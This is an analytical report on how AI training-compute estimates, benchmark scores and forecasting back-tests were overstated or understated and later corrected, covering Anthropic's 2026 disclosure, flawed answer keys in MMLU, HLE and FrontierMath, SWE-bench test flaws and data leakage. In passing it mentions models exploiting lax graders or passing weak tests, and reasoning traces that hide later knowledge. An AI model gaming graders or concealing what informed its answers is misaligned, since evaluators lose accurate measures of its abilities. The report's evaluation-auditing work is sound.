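Sevilla and colleagues compared different methods on a few papers and expected most of their estimates to be accurate to within a factor of about two. If training compute doubles every six months, a twofold error moves the date on which the trend appears to reach a given level by six months in either direction. Their figures also cover only the final training run, because papers often leave out earlier trial runs.

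OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training data when it released the model in March 2023. Outsiders had to wait until July, four months later, for figures from which to estimate its training compute. The research firm SemiAnalysis then reported that OpenAI had used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at 32 to 36 percent of their peak speed. Each chip can perform 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at peak, so these figures imply a total of between 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The range is this narrow only because it treats the reported number of chips as exact, and an error of a third in that number would change the total by a third.

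Extrapolating from a developer's earlier models can produce larger errors. Each GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations, but it broke the pattern in 2025.

Company spending is also a weak guide to training compute. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That money also pays for experiments and for running models for customers, so spending can grow much faster than the compute used to train any one model.

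### Anthropic's correction in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their training-compute estimates. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, mainly asked whether laboratories could use a model's error in predicting text to set limits on AI development. He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high.

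Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same point that day, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He argued that compute has been a poorer measure of progress than outsiders expected, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. He acknowledged that publishing the figures could help competitors. Anthropic has an interest in appearing efficient, but only it has the actual figures.

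Outsiders began revising their estimates almost at once. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the total includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training, so omitting that stage could not explain why the total was lower than other estimates. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ operations on about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. He now thought Anthropic might have used 25,000 chips' worth of compute, in a more precise number format that halves the chips' speed. Together, these changes would reduce his estimate to a quarter, or 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

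Nesov had based his estimate partly on the prices of Anthropic's models and the profit it seemed to make on them. That calculation requires assumptions about the number format, chip utilization and the amount of training data, and several combinations of these fit the same prices. He also noted that the disclosure covers "most" models, so the largest ones, such as Fable and Mythos, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

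A correction like this changes the date on which a model appears to cross a compute threshold. If estimates are too high by a factor k and compute grows steadily, then

Delay in crossing = doubling time × log₂(k)

| Estimates too high by | Delay if compute doubles every 6 months | Delay if compute doubles every 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 10 months |
| 4 times | 12 months | 20 months |
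| 10 times | 20 months | 33 months |

Suppose outsiders estimate that a developer's largest model in January 2026 used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that its compute doubles every six months. Their trend line passes 10²⁶ in mid-March 2025. If the model actually used a quarter of their estimate, the developer does not reach 10²⁶ until mid-March 2026.

If outsiders had published their estimates promptly, anyone who treated 10²⁶ operations as a warning would have raised the alarm in March 2025, 18 months before an event in September 2026. The corrected data would have given only six months' notice. The extra year came entirely from the overestimate, which could also have caused false alarms.

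The calculation assumes that outsiders' estimates were always wrong by the same factor, but the error may have grown as Anthropic's methods improved. If the estimates were correct in early 2024 but four times too high by early 2026, the apparent 16-fold growth over those two years was really fourfold. The doubling time would rise from six months to twelve, and every projection from the old trend would need to change.

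Later crossings are not necessarily reassuring. The disclosure didn't change what the Claude models could do, so the lower figures mean that their abilities took less compute than people had thought. backslashN worried that this undermines proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, which may still be more than 10²⁶ operations.

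The same issue affects legislation. When Anthropic supported California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, it described 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for regulation. McCandlish said that since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, because the higher threshold can miss capable models. If training compute doubles every six months, models would reach a threshold ten times lower about 20 months earlier, more than offsetting a fourfold overestimate.

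## 2020–2026: Benchmark scores that were later corrected

Like estimates of training compute, benchmark scores often need correcting. Errors can come from the questions, the grading, the test conditions or the choice of which results to publish. They can make a capability appear to have arrived later than it did, if the score was too low, or earlier, if it was too high.

| Fault | Usual effect on the score | The capability appears |
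|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | Too low | Too late |
| Grader rejects correct work | Too low | Too late |
| Grader accepts wrong work, or the model exploits it | Too high | Too early |
| Test questions in the training data | Too high | Too early |
| Weak prompts, missing tools or a small computing budget | Too low | Too late |
| More help than ordinary users get | Too high for those users | Too early for them |
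| Developer publishes only its best result | Too high | Too early |

### Faulty answer keys

MMLU, one of the benchmarks in Steinhardt's forecasting contest, came out in September 2020 with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Nearly four years later, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) systematically checked its answers. Annotators reviewed 100 random questions per subject, from 30 subjects at first and later from all 57, judging whether each question was properly presented and then whether the official answer was right. Based on these annotated questions, called MMLU-Redux, the paper estimated that about 6.5 percent of MMLU's questions contain an error. In the virology sample, 57 percent of the questions had one.

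The effect on scores is easy to work out if a share e of the keys is wrong and the grader marks every correct answer to those questions as wrong. Assume also that the model is equally good at the sound and the faulty questions, and that its own mistakes never happen to match a faulty key. Then

Observed accuracy ≈ true accuracy × (1 − e)

If 6 percent of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a model that scores 90 percent has a true accuracy of 0.90 ÷ 0.94, or about 96 percent. Nearly six of its ten apparent mistakes per hundred questions are correct answers marked wrong. If true accuracy is rising by one point a month, a warning rule with a threshold of 90 percent is triggered almost six months late. A threshold of 95 percent is never reached, because even a perfect model scores only 94 percent.

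This ceiling also matters for composite indices. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It acknowledges that errors in a benchmark can keep scores below 100 percent, but its basic model sets the maximum score at 100 percent for every benchmark.

A reader who knows e can correct a score on the day it comes out, as with the predictable errors of the Noise Agency. But the formula works only if its assumptions hold. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems from October 2021, shows how they can fail. In March 2025 researchers at MIT published GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned version of its 1,319-question test set. They ran several leading models on the questions and inspected the 219 on which at least one model disagreed with the answer key. They removed 110 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and corrected the answers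 to 10.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B each made 45 mistakes on the old test, a score of 96.6 percent. On the revised test, Claude made 2 and Llama made 17, a roughly eightfold difference that the faulty questions had hidden. Llama's answers must have matched the old key on more of the questions that the researchers later removed or changed, either by luck or because the official answers were in its training data.

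A fuller formula allows for such matches:

Observed accuracy = (1 − e) × (accuracy on sound questions) + e × g

Here g is the share of faulty questions on which the grader happens to accept the model's answer. The simpler formula applies when g is zero and the model would do equally well on both kinds of question.

People are still finding errors in MMLU. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a 1 December 2026 study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance at the University of Colorado Boulder. They ran 12 models on 5,406 questions and found 63 wrong answer keys among the 69 disputed questions. That is only 1.2 percent of the questions tested, but the method can miss a wrong key when some of the models agree with it.

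### Hard benchmarks collect bad questions

Benchmark makers often look for questions that current models can't answer, which tends to concentrate errors in the answer key. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and the makers keep only those that a leading model "fails". If the model can answer 90 percent of the 950 sound questions, 95 of them remain. All 50 faulty questions also remain, because the key marks the right answer wrong. The share of faulty questions has risen from 5 percent to 34 percent. Expert reviewers can remove some of them but may miss others.

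*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, HLE, that used a filter of this kind. Its makers collected difficult questions from specialists in many subjects and rejected those that leading models answered correctly. They then paid the public to find mistakes. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, they removed the errors found this way, along with questions that were easy to look up, and finalised a set of 2,500 questions in April 2025. Scores barely changed. That July, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29 percent of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research.

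The most detailed audit was *HLE-Verified*, published in February 2026 by Zhai, Wang and colleagues. Outside specialists judged each question and its answer, and leading models made eight attempts at it. When a question was faulty but repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections, and a final group of experts chose between them or combined them. The audit kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and classed 689 as uncertain.

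One faulty question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. The task was to say how often the second model accepts the first one's draft if the two are identical. The answer key put the rate below 100 percent because different chip operations round numbers slightly differently. In theory the rate is exactly 100 percent, so the key marked the correct answer wrong.

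Many of the revisions changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores. Changes to questions and answers, however, raised the scores of all the models in the comparison. These are four of the results on questions without images:

| Model | Original HLE | Revised HLE | Gain in points | Value of e the simple formula implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 7.8 | 16% |
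| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 7.9 | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 10.0 | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 11.5 | 32% |

The last column varies between models because the faulty questions differed from the rest, which the simple formula does not account for. GPT-5.2 scored 14 percent on them before the repairs and 52 percent afterwards, compared with roughly 40 percent on the rest of the exam. The filter would produce this pattern, since some of these questions were never especially hard and passed it only because their answer keys were wrong. Weaker models had the most to gain from the repairs, so the faults had made the differences between models look larger than they were, though no model overtook another after the repairs.

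The revised scores also have weaknesses. Zhai and colleagues used models to help check the repairs, which could bias the new answer keys towards answers that models tend to give. Several of the researchers also work on Alibaba's Qwen models. One of these was in the comparison, although it gained no more than the other models. The 689 uncertain questions may still be lowering scores.

The exam's makers have since issued a refined version, HLE-Diamond. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes it as 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. In October 2026 the firm measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68 percent on HLE-Diamond. That score is not comparable with scores from the original exam, because nobody can tell from the two numbers how much of the rise came from better models and how much from better questions.

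### How far estimates of the error rate can miss

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, in November 2024 and later expanded it to 350 problems. It knew from the start that some were faulty and estimated the share at 7 percent, as it later recalled in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. On 11 May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then went through them. By 12 June, Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the set, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

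On the old version, GPT-5.4 Pro solved about half the problems in Tiers 1–3, the easier part of the set. Dividing that score by the share of sound problems would imply a true accuracy of 54 percent if 7 percent of the problems were faulty, and 75 percent if a third were. This is only an illustration, since the faulty problems may not resemble the sound ones.

The errors also cast doubt on an earlier forecast. Epoch AI had combined many runs of different models and estimated that the models of the time could together solve at most 70 percent of the problems, however often they tried. But if a third of the problems had fatal errors, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67 percent. Errors in the benchmark were therefore probably part of the reason the models appeared to have reached a limit.

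As models become better than the people who write the questions, evaluators learn more from disagreements between the two. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used 50 unpublished research calculations contributed by physicists, and did not exclude problems because AI could solve them. The evaluators at first thought that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several wrong. When they took these back to the physicists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Wherever a solution was corrected, Astra's answer matched the corrected one. Its published score was 49 out of 50.

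The physicists made these corrections before the paper came out in October 2026, so readers never saw the lower score. If the evaluators had trusted the human solutions, the paper would have understated what Astra could do, and the error might have lasted for years.

### Tests that reject good code and accept bad code

SWE-bench, released in October 2023, gives a model a real software bug and runs automated tests on its repair. These tests can reject a correct repair if they check for a detail that isn't in the bug report, or accept an incorrect one if they check too little.

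In 2024 OpenAI paid 93 software developers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. They judged that 61 percent had tests that might reject valid repairs and 38 percent had unclear descriptions. OpenAI then published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that passed the review. GPT-4o, which had solved 16 percent of the original tasks, solved 33 percent of these. Some of the increase could have come from dropping harder tasks, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

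Two months after an audit doubled one model's score on SWE-bench, Reem Aleithan and colleagues reported in *SWE-Bench+* that another score was too high. They examined the repairs that had passed when GPT-4 ran in SWE-agent, a program that lets a model edit and test code. In 33 percent of them, the solution was already in the bug report or the comments below it. Another 31 percent had passed only because the tests were weak. Without these cases, the success rate fell from 12.5 percent to 4.0 percent.

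In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores even on the verified tasks. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve and found that at least 59 percent of them, or about 82 tasks, had flawed tests or descriptions. Those made up about 16 percent of the whole set. By then the best published score was 80.9 percent. If faulty tests were the only problem, the simple formula would correct that score to a true success rate of about 97 percent.

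But OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce some of the original human repairs or details of the task descriptions from memory. A model that remembers the official repair can pass even an unfair test, which makes its score too high. Unfair tests otherwise make scores too low, so nobody can tell from the score alone whether the models reached a given level earlier or later than it suggests. Tests of forecasting ability have a similar problem when a model has already seen the outcomes.

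Graders in other benchmarks also reject correct work. On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced slightly higher scores after it made its grading more robust. One change fixed a test of banking tasks that had wrongly graded some models after they recovered from a problem. The overall rankings stayed much the same.

### One model under different conditions

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, on which no earlier model had passed 2 percent. When the company released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10 percent.

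A careful reader could have expected a lower figure. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch AI points out that the announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each included two scores, one of at least 25 percent and one of at most 10 percent. Epoch AI's test of o3-mini gave 11 percent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal setup or let its models compute for longer. OpenAI may also have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290.

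Both scores can be right. The 25 percent score shows what OpenAI could do with a large computing budget, and the 10 percent score shows what a customer could do with the released model four months later, in April. Treating 25 percent as the released model's capability dates that capability too early, while treating 10 percent as the limit of what was possible in April dates the higher capability too late.

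Scores also depend on evaluators' settings. In November 2025, Epoch AI noticed that models kept reaching the limit on how much they could reason. It raised the limit tenfold but reran only some of the recent, high-performing models. Technical failures can count as wrong answers, too. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on the 48 hardest problems in July 2025, connection errors affected eight of them. The published score was 2 percent, or one problem solved.

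Giving a model more tools does not always raise its score. In TheoPhysEval, Astra solved 49 problems with web access and 46 without, but the Chinese model GLM 5.3 solved 21 with it and 26 without. GLM made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, which carried through to the later ones. Chandra and colleagues ran each test only once, so a single error could change a score by several points. Collections of published scores mix results obtained under these different conditions. Ho and colleagues warn that the results they took from outside sources generally did not use the same setup for every model.

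OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has most of the solutions, though Epoch AI keeps some private. This access could inflate the scores of OpenAI's models. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the Tiers 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the others. On the hardest problems, it solved 25 percent of those whose solutions OpenAI had and 55 percent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the test gives no clear sign that access inflated the score. But with only 20 of the hardest problems held back, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

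### Choosing which results to report

Chatbot Arena users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, which are used to rank the models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed two million of these comparisons and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

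Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 versions have the same true rating, and the votes measure each one with a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after publication would gradually correct it, but the headlines report the first score, which comes out before that correction.

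The version of a model that ranks highly may not be the one released to the public. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had tuned for conversation, took second place. The downloadable version entered the ranking about a week later, in 32nd place.

Private testing also gives companies more of the users' prompts to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 30 percent. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they disclose that they tested private versions themselves to measure the advantage.

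GPT-4's result on the American bar exam was misleading for a different reason. In March 2023 OpenAI reported a score of 298 out of 400 and placed it around the 90th percentile of test takers. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, reassessed that ranking in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, published in a journal in March 2024. The 90th percentile figure seemed to come from a comparison with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. Compared with July's candidates, GPT-4 was at about the 68th percentile. Compared with only those who had passed, it was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

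Martínez also questioned how the essays had been graded, but the main correction did not change the score of 298. The date given for AI passing the bar exam was therefore still right, but the claim that a model had outperformed nine in ten candidates was wrong.

### How long the corrections took

The delays below run from the benchmark's release if the benchmark made the score wrong, and otherwise from the announcement of the score.

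| Case | First figure | Corrected figure | Months until correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU questions with errors | No estimate | About 6.5% | 45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GSM8K | 96.6% | 99.8% | 41 |
| FrontierMath problems with errors | 7% | 42% | 19 |
| SWE-bench Verified tasks with flaws | None known | At least 16% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 on HLE | 33.4% | 43.3% | 13 |
| GPT-4 on the bar exam | 90th percentile | 68th percentile | 12 |
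| SWE-agent with GPT-4 on SWE-bench | 12.5% | 4.0% | 12 |
| GPT-4o on SWE-bench | 16% | 33% | 10 |
| o3 on FrontierMath | More than 25% | About 10% | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena | 2nd place | 32nd place | Less than 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra on TheoPhysEval | Lower, unpublished | 98% | 0 |

Public corrections came fastest when outsiders could test a released model against a claim that had attracted attention. Faulty answer keys usually took longer to correct, perhaps because a specialist needs hours to check one and a low score seldom looks suspicious. These cases include only errors that somebody noticed, so they can't show how long a typical error lasts.

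The delay also depended on what people read. Martínez posted a preprint in May 2023, two months after OpenAI's announcement, so a lawyer who followed the research could have learned of the correction ten months before someone who read only the journal.

### Which score to use

The original score is the right one for dating when a warning sign could be read (R), and the corrected score is the right one for dating when the capability arrived (A).

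A rule that fires when a model scores 45 percent on HLE would not have fired for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, because the model scored 40.4 percent with the original key in Zhai and colleagues' test. With the corrected key it scored 48.2 percent, which puts A in November at the latest. But the corrected key dates from February 2026, so nobody could have used it to read the signal before then. People who followed only the original leaderboard waited even longer. A table dated 1 May 2026 in Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists a later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 46.4 percent.

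If the event came in September 2026, the apparent lead time was ten months. Readers of the corrected exam had seven months, and readers of the leaderboard had at least four. The comparison is approximate because the leaderboard includes questions with images, which the audit's scores exclude.

An alarm triggered by a benchmark score still counts as an alarm if the score is later corrected downward. A rule with a threshold of 20 percent on FrontierMath would have triggered an alarm in December 2024 on OpenAI's announcement, even though Epoch AI later measured 10 percent. Whether that was a false alarm depends on the event the rule was meant to predict. The alarm should be judged against what OpenAI could do if the event would happen inside the company, and against what the released model could do if it would happen among customers.

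Forecasts that are settled by a benchmark score also need a rule about corrections. The answer to "Will any model reach 90 percent by June?" can depend on whether the original or corrected answer key is used. As with revised output figures, it is usually fairest to use the version that the question named when people made their forecasts.

To estimate a growth rate, an analyst should compare models' scores on the same version of a benchmark. Using original SWE-bench scores for GPT-4o's predecessors and a SWE-bench Verified score for GPT-4o would add a doubling that came only from the change of tasks. But older models often have no corrected scores. When Epoch AI corrected the statement of one FrontierMath problem in January 2026, it retested only the models that had scored above 10 percent on the hardest tier. That saved money and probably missed little, because weaker models were unlikely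 to solve the problem. When a correction also affects easy questions, updating only the strongest models' scores makes progress look faster than it was. METR also had to decide whether to retest older models when it changed the tasks it uses to measure time horizons.

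## 2021–2026: Back-tests that use information from after the forecast date

A back-test applies a forecasting method to past dates to find out when it would first have raised an alarm and how much lead time that would have given. Leakage, the use of information from after the forecast date, usually makes the alarm come too early, so the back-test overestimates the lead time.

A real-time test excludes later revisions to the data, but the forecasting method may still reflect later knowledge if it was designed or trained after the event. The choice of questions can also leak information if the analyst already knows the outcomes.

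### Epidemic data with issue dates

In April 2020 the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University opened a database of COVID-19 indicators for the United States. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes more than 170 series, including reported cases, insurance claims, symptom surveys and internet searches. Every record has a "time value", the day the tests or doctor's visits took place, and an issue date, the day the database published that figure. Researchers can therefore request the data as they stood on any past date, but they get the latest version if they don't specify a date.

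For indicators based on insurance claims, the first figure differed from the final one by a median of over 10 percent, and figures usually took about 30 days to come within 5 percent of their final values. The direction of the error varied by place, with early figures for doctor's visits in June 2020 too high in Arizona and too low in New York. Because these errors were fairly regular, a statistical model could learn to correct them.

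Case counts were less predictable. On 16 July 2020 San Antonio reported 4,810 cases that had built up over the previous two weeks. Data compilers often try to move such a batch back to the days when the cases occurred. The latest data may then show a rise starting at the beginning of the month, although readers at the time could not see it until the middle.

In a companion study, *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) measured how much difference the vintages make. They forecast case rates one to three weeks ahead in 306 hospital regions with a simple model based on recent cases, then added one indicator at a time. For every forecast date, they refitted the models on the data available that day. When they repeated the exercise with finalised data, the forecasts appeared up to 10 percent more accurate.

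Using finalised data also changed how the indicators compared. Two of them measured the share of doctor's visits for COVID-like symptoms, using claims from different companies. They did equally well on finalised data, but on the vintages one clearly improved the forecasts while the other hardly helped, because its early figures were less reliable.

The indicators helped most when cases were flat or falling, and their lead over cases was weakest when cases were rising. An average lead time for the whole period would therefore exaggerate the warning before a surge. The one exception was Google searches about loss of smell or taste, which improved forecasts on average during upswings. But Google did not publish this series until September 2020, and then with a delay of at least a week. McDonald and colleagues had no record of the values available on each date, so for this indicator alone they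 used the finalised values with no delay, which no forecaster could have had at the time.

Even an obvious leading indicator may not rise before the outcome it is meant to predict. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* (Reich, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that case counts did not consistently lead hospital admissions in California or Massachusetts, even though people usually catch COVID-19 some time before they go to hospital. In Massachusetts, cases rose first in spring 2021, but admissions rose first in summer 2022. Adding case counts to a forecast of admissions improved it only slightly and inconsistently.

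That study also shows how researchers can introduce leakage. Reich and colleagues had set aside the later data for a final test. When they ran it, some models did badly because health departments had begun to record zero cases at weekends. The researchers smoothed the data, chose the models again and repeated the test. They argue that a forecaster at the time would have done much the same, but acknowledge that changing the method after seeing the test results is a limitation.

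### An 11 percent improvement that depended on revised data

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses forecasts from "hubs", where many research teams submit predictions that the organisers combine into an ensemble. The ensemble is hard to beat, so developers of AI systems have started to use it as a benchmark. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün et al., 2025), later published in *Nature*, describes a Google system called ERA, which uses a language model to write forecasting programs, tests them and keeps improving the ones that score well. In a back-test on COVID-19 hospital admissions for the 2024/25 season, ERA's average error score was 25.9, 11 percent lower than the CDC ensemble's 29.1.

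The measure is the weighted interval score, which rewards a forecaster for giving narrow ranges that contain the result. In the form that McDonald and colleagues use, each range scores

α × (width of the range) + 2 × (distance from the range to the result)

Here α is the chance the forecaster leaves for a result outside the range, and the distance is zero if the result falls inside it. For example, an 80 percent range of 100 to 150 admissions has an α of 0.2. If 130 people are admitted, the score is 0.2 × 50, or 10. If 170 are admitted, the result is 20 above the range, which adds 2 × 20 and brings the score to 50. The full score combines ranges of several widths with the central estimate, and lower is better.

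*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, August 2026) argued that nearly all of ERA's improvement over the CDC ensemble came from leakage. The teams behind the ensemble had forecast from the figures available each week, while ERA had used the corrected figures from after the season. Aygün and colleagues had said they ignored this difference, but attributed the gain to better forecasting.

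Bracher and Funk obtained the forecasts from Aygün's team and sorted 1,430 combinations of state and week by how much the latest figure available to forecasters later changed. They then divided ERA's average score by the ensemble's within each group:

| Later revision of the latest figure | Share of state-weeks | ERA's score ÷ ensemble's score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 20% | 1.00 | None |
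| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 | 8% |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 | 5% |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 | 10% |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 | 31% |

Percentage changes tend to be largest in small states, where a few late reports can double the count. Bracher and Funk therefore also sorted the cases by the number of admissions added or removed, and got a similar result. ERA had no advantage where the count changed by at most one admission, and a 19 percent advantage where it changed by more than 25.

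Much of the improvement came from a few cases. The nine cases with the largest revisions made up less than 1 percent of the sample but accounted for 20 percent of the total improvement. Forecasts for the week of 28 December 2024, a time of year when holidays disrupt reporting, accounted for 28 percent.

Bracher and Funk's evidence is indirect because they did not rerun ERA on the original data. ERA had no advantage when the data were stable, which is hard to explain if it was really the better forecaster. A system that was good at predicting revisions would also gain most in weeks with large ones, but ERA already had the corrected figures, so it had no revisions to predict. Bracher and Funk acknowledge that matching the CDC ensemble would still have been impressive.

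The system has since passed a stricter test. In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report on a revised version whose forecasts they submitted during the 2025/26 season, before anyone knew the results. It ranked first for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus, the three diseases tested. This doesn't validate the earlier 11 percent figure, because the new version combined many models instead of picking one, and the rankings of forecasters can change a lot from year to year.

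### Language models that may have seen the outcome

Researchers can also use language models to study what people could have foreseen, by asking a model a question as if it were 2021 and comparing its forecast with what happened. But the model may have been trained on text written after 2021. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes leakage through the input data from leakage through the model's parameters. Using data as it stood on the forecast date prevents only leakage through the input. Ahmed notes the same limit for models of economic time series.

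*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives an example from central banking. A model that reads a Federal Reserve statement from 2021 may correctly predict that inflation will rise. It could have inferred this from the statement or learned it from 2022 articles in its training text.

Search tools are another source of leakage. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for "Nihon Hidankyo", the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, limited to results from January to September of that year. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize. Website owners often update pages without changing the date, and sidebars and comments can contain more recent news.

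Search ranking can leak later information even when every page is correctly dated. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned pages about American politics, although the date had no strong political meaning until the 2021 attack on the Capitol. A search for "wuhan" limited to the time before the pandemic prominently ranked the city's Institute of Virology. The pages existed, but a reader at the time would probably not have found them at the top. Paleka and colleagues suggest using simple keyword search or older ranking models, though these may give worse results.

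The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and a researcher uses the question in a back-test in 2025. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the researcher can only know the answer in 2025 if it is "no". Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one well-known dataset and at least 10 percent in another. They propose including a question only if the researcher could have confirmed the answer by the time of the back-test, whatever it turned out to be.

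Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different bias, because journalists mostly report things that happened. One dataset includes a question nobody would have thought to ask in October 2024, about whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular Detroit block early that November. Even weak classifiers could answer over 80 percent of the dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly by exploiting such patterns.

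A researcher can avoid many of these problems by asking only about events after the model's training data end. The model's release date is a safer limit than the developer's stated cutoff, which may be wrong. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o released in August 2024. That version normally responded that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date and place. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October.

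### Telling a model to forget

It would be more convenient to tell the model to ignore what it learned after a certain date. One prompt in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tells the model that its memory ends on 31 December of a chosen year, and that it must assume it never learned anything later, however obvious it seems. Fischhoff similarly told his students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and the prompt works about as badly as his instruction did.

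Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested nine models on up to 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these, 201 resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff, and the rest resolved after all the cutoffs. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, and measured error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both sets.

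The instruction closed only 48 percent of the gap. It closed 91 percent on business questions but 33 percent on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get far more coverage in the training text. The two sets of questions seem to have been about equally difficult, since people's early forecasts on Metaculus had average errors of 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one.

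Reading a model's written reasoning did not reveal the problem. An audit found that about 98 percent of the explanations made no reference to later events, yet the forecasts were still too good. Models trained specifically to reason made slightly fewer such references but had a larger gap (0.097, compared with 0.067 for the others). In a more obvious case, Gemini 2.5 Flash put the chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 at 100 percent, on the grounds that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified.

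### How much leakage changes the lead time

Comparing a model's accuracy on questions resolved before and after its training cutoff is an unreliable way to measure leakage. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) compared older and newer questions for five leading models, using only questions resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the answers could have been in the training data, but four of the five models still did significantly better on the older questions. Models have fresher background knowledge about events soon after their cutoff, which produces the same pattern as leakage.

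This objection also affects Li and colleagues' best check. On the same questions about late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, had an error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September. Some of DeepSeek's advantage may have come from knowing recent background rather than the answers themselves. But the distinction hardly matters for reconstructing what a forecaster could have expected in January 2023, because both kinds of knowledge came later.

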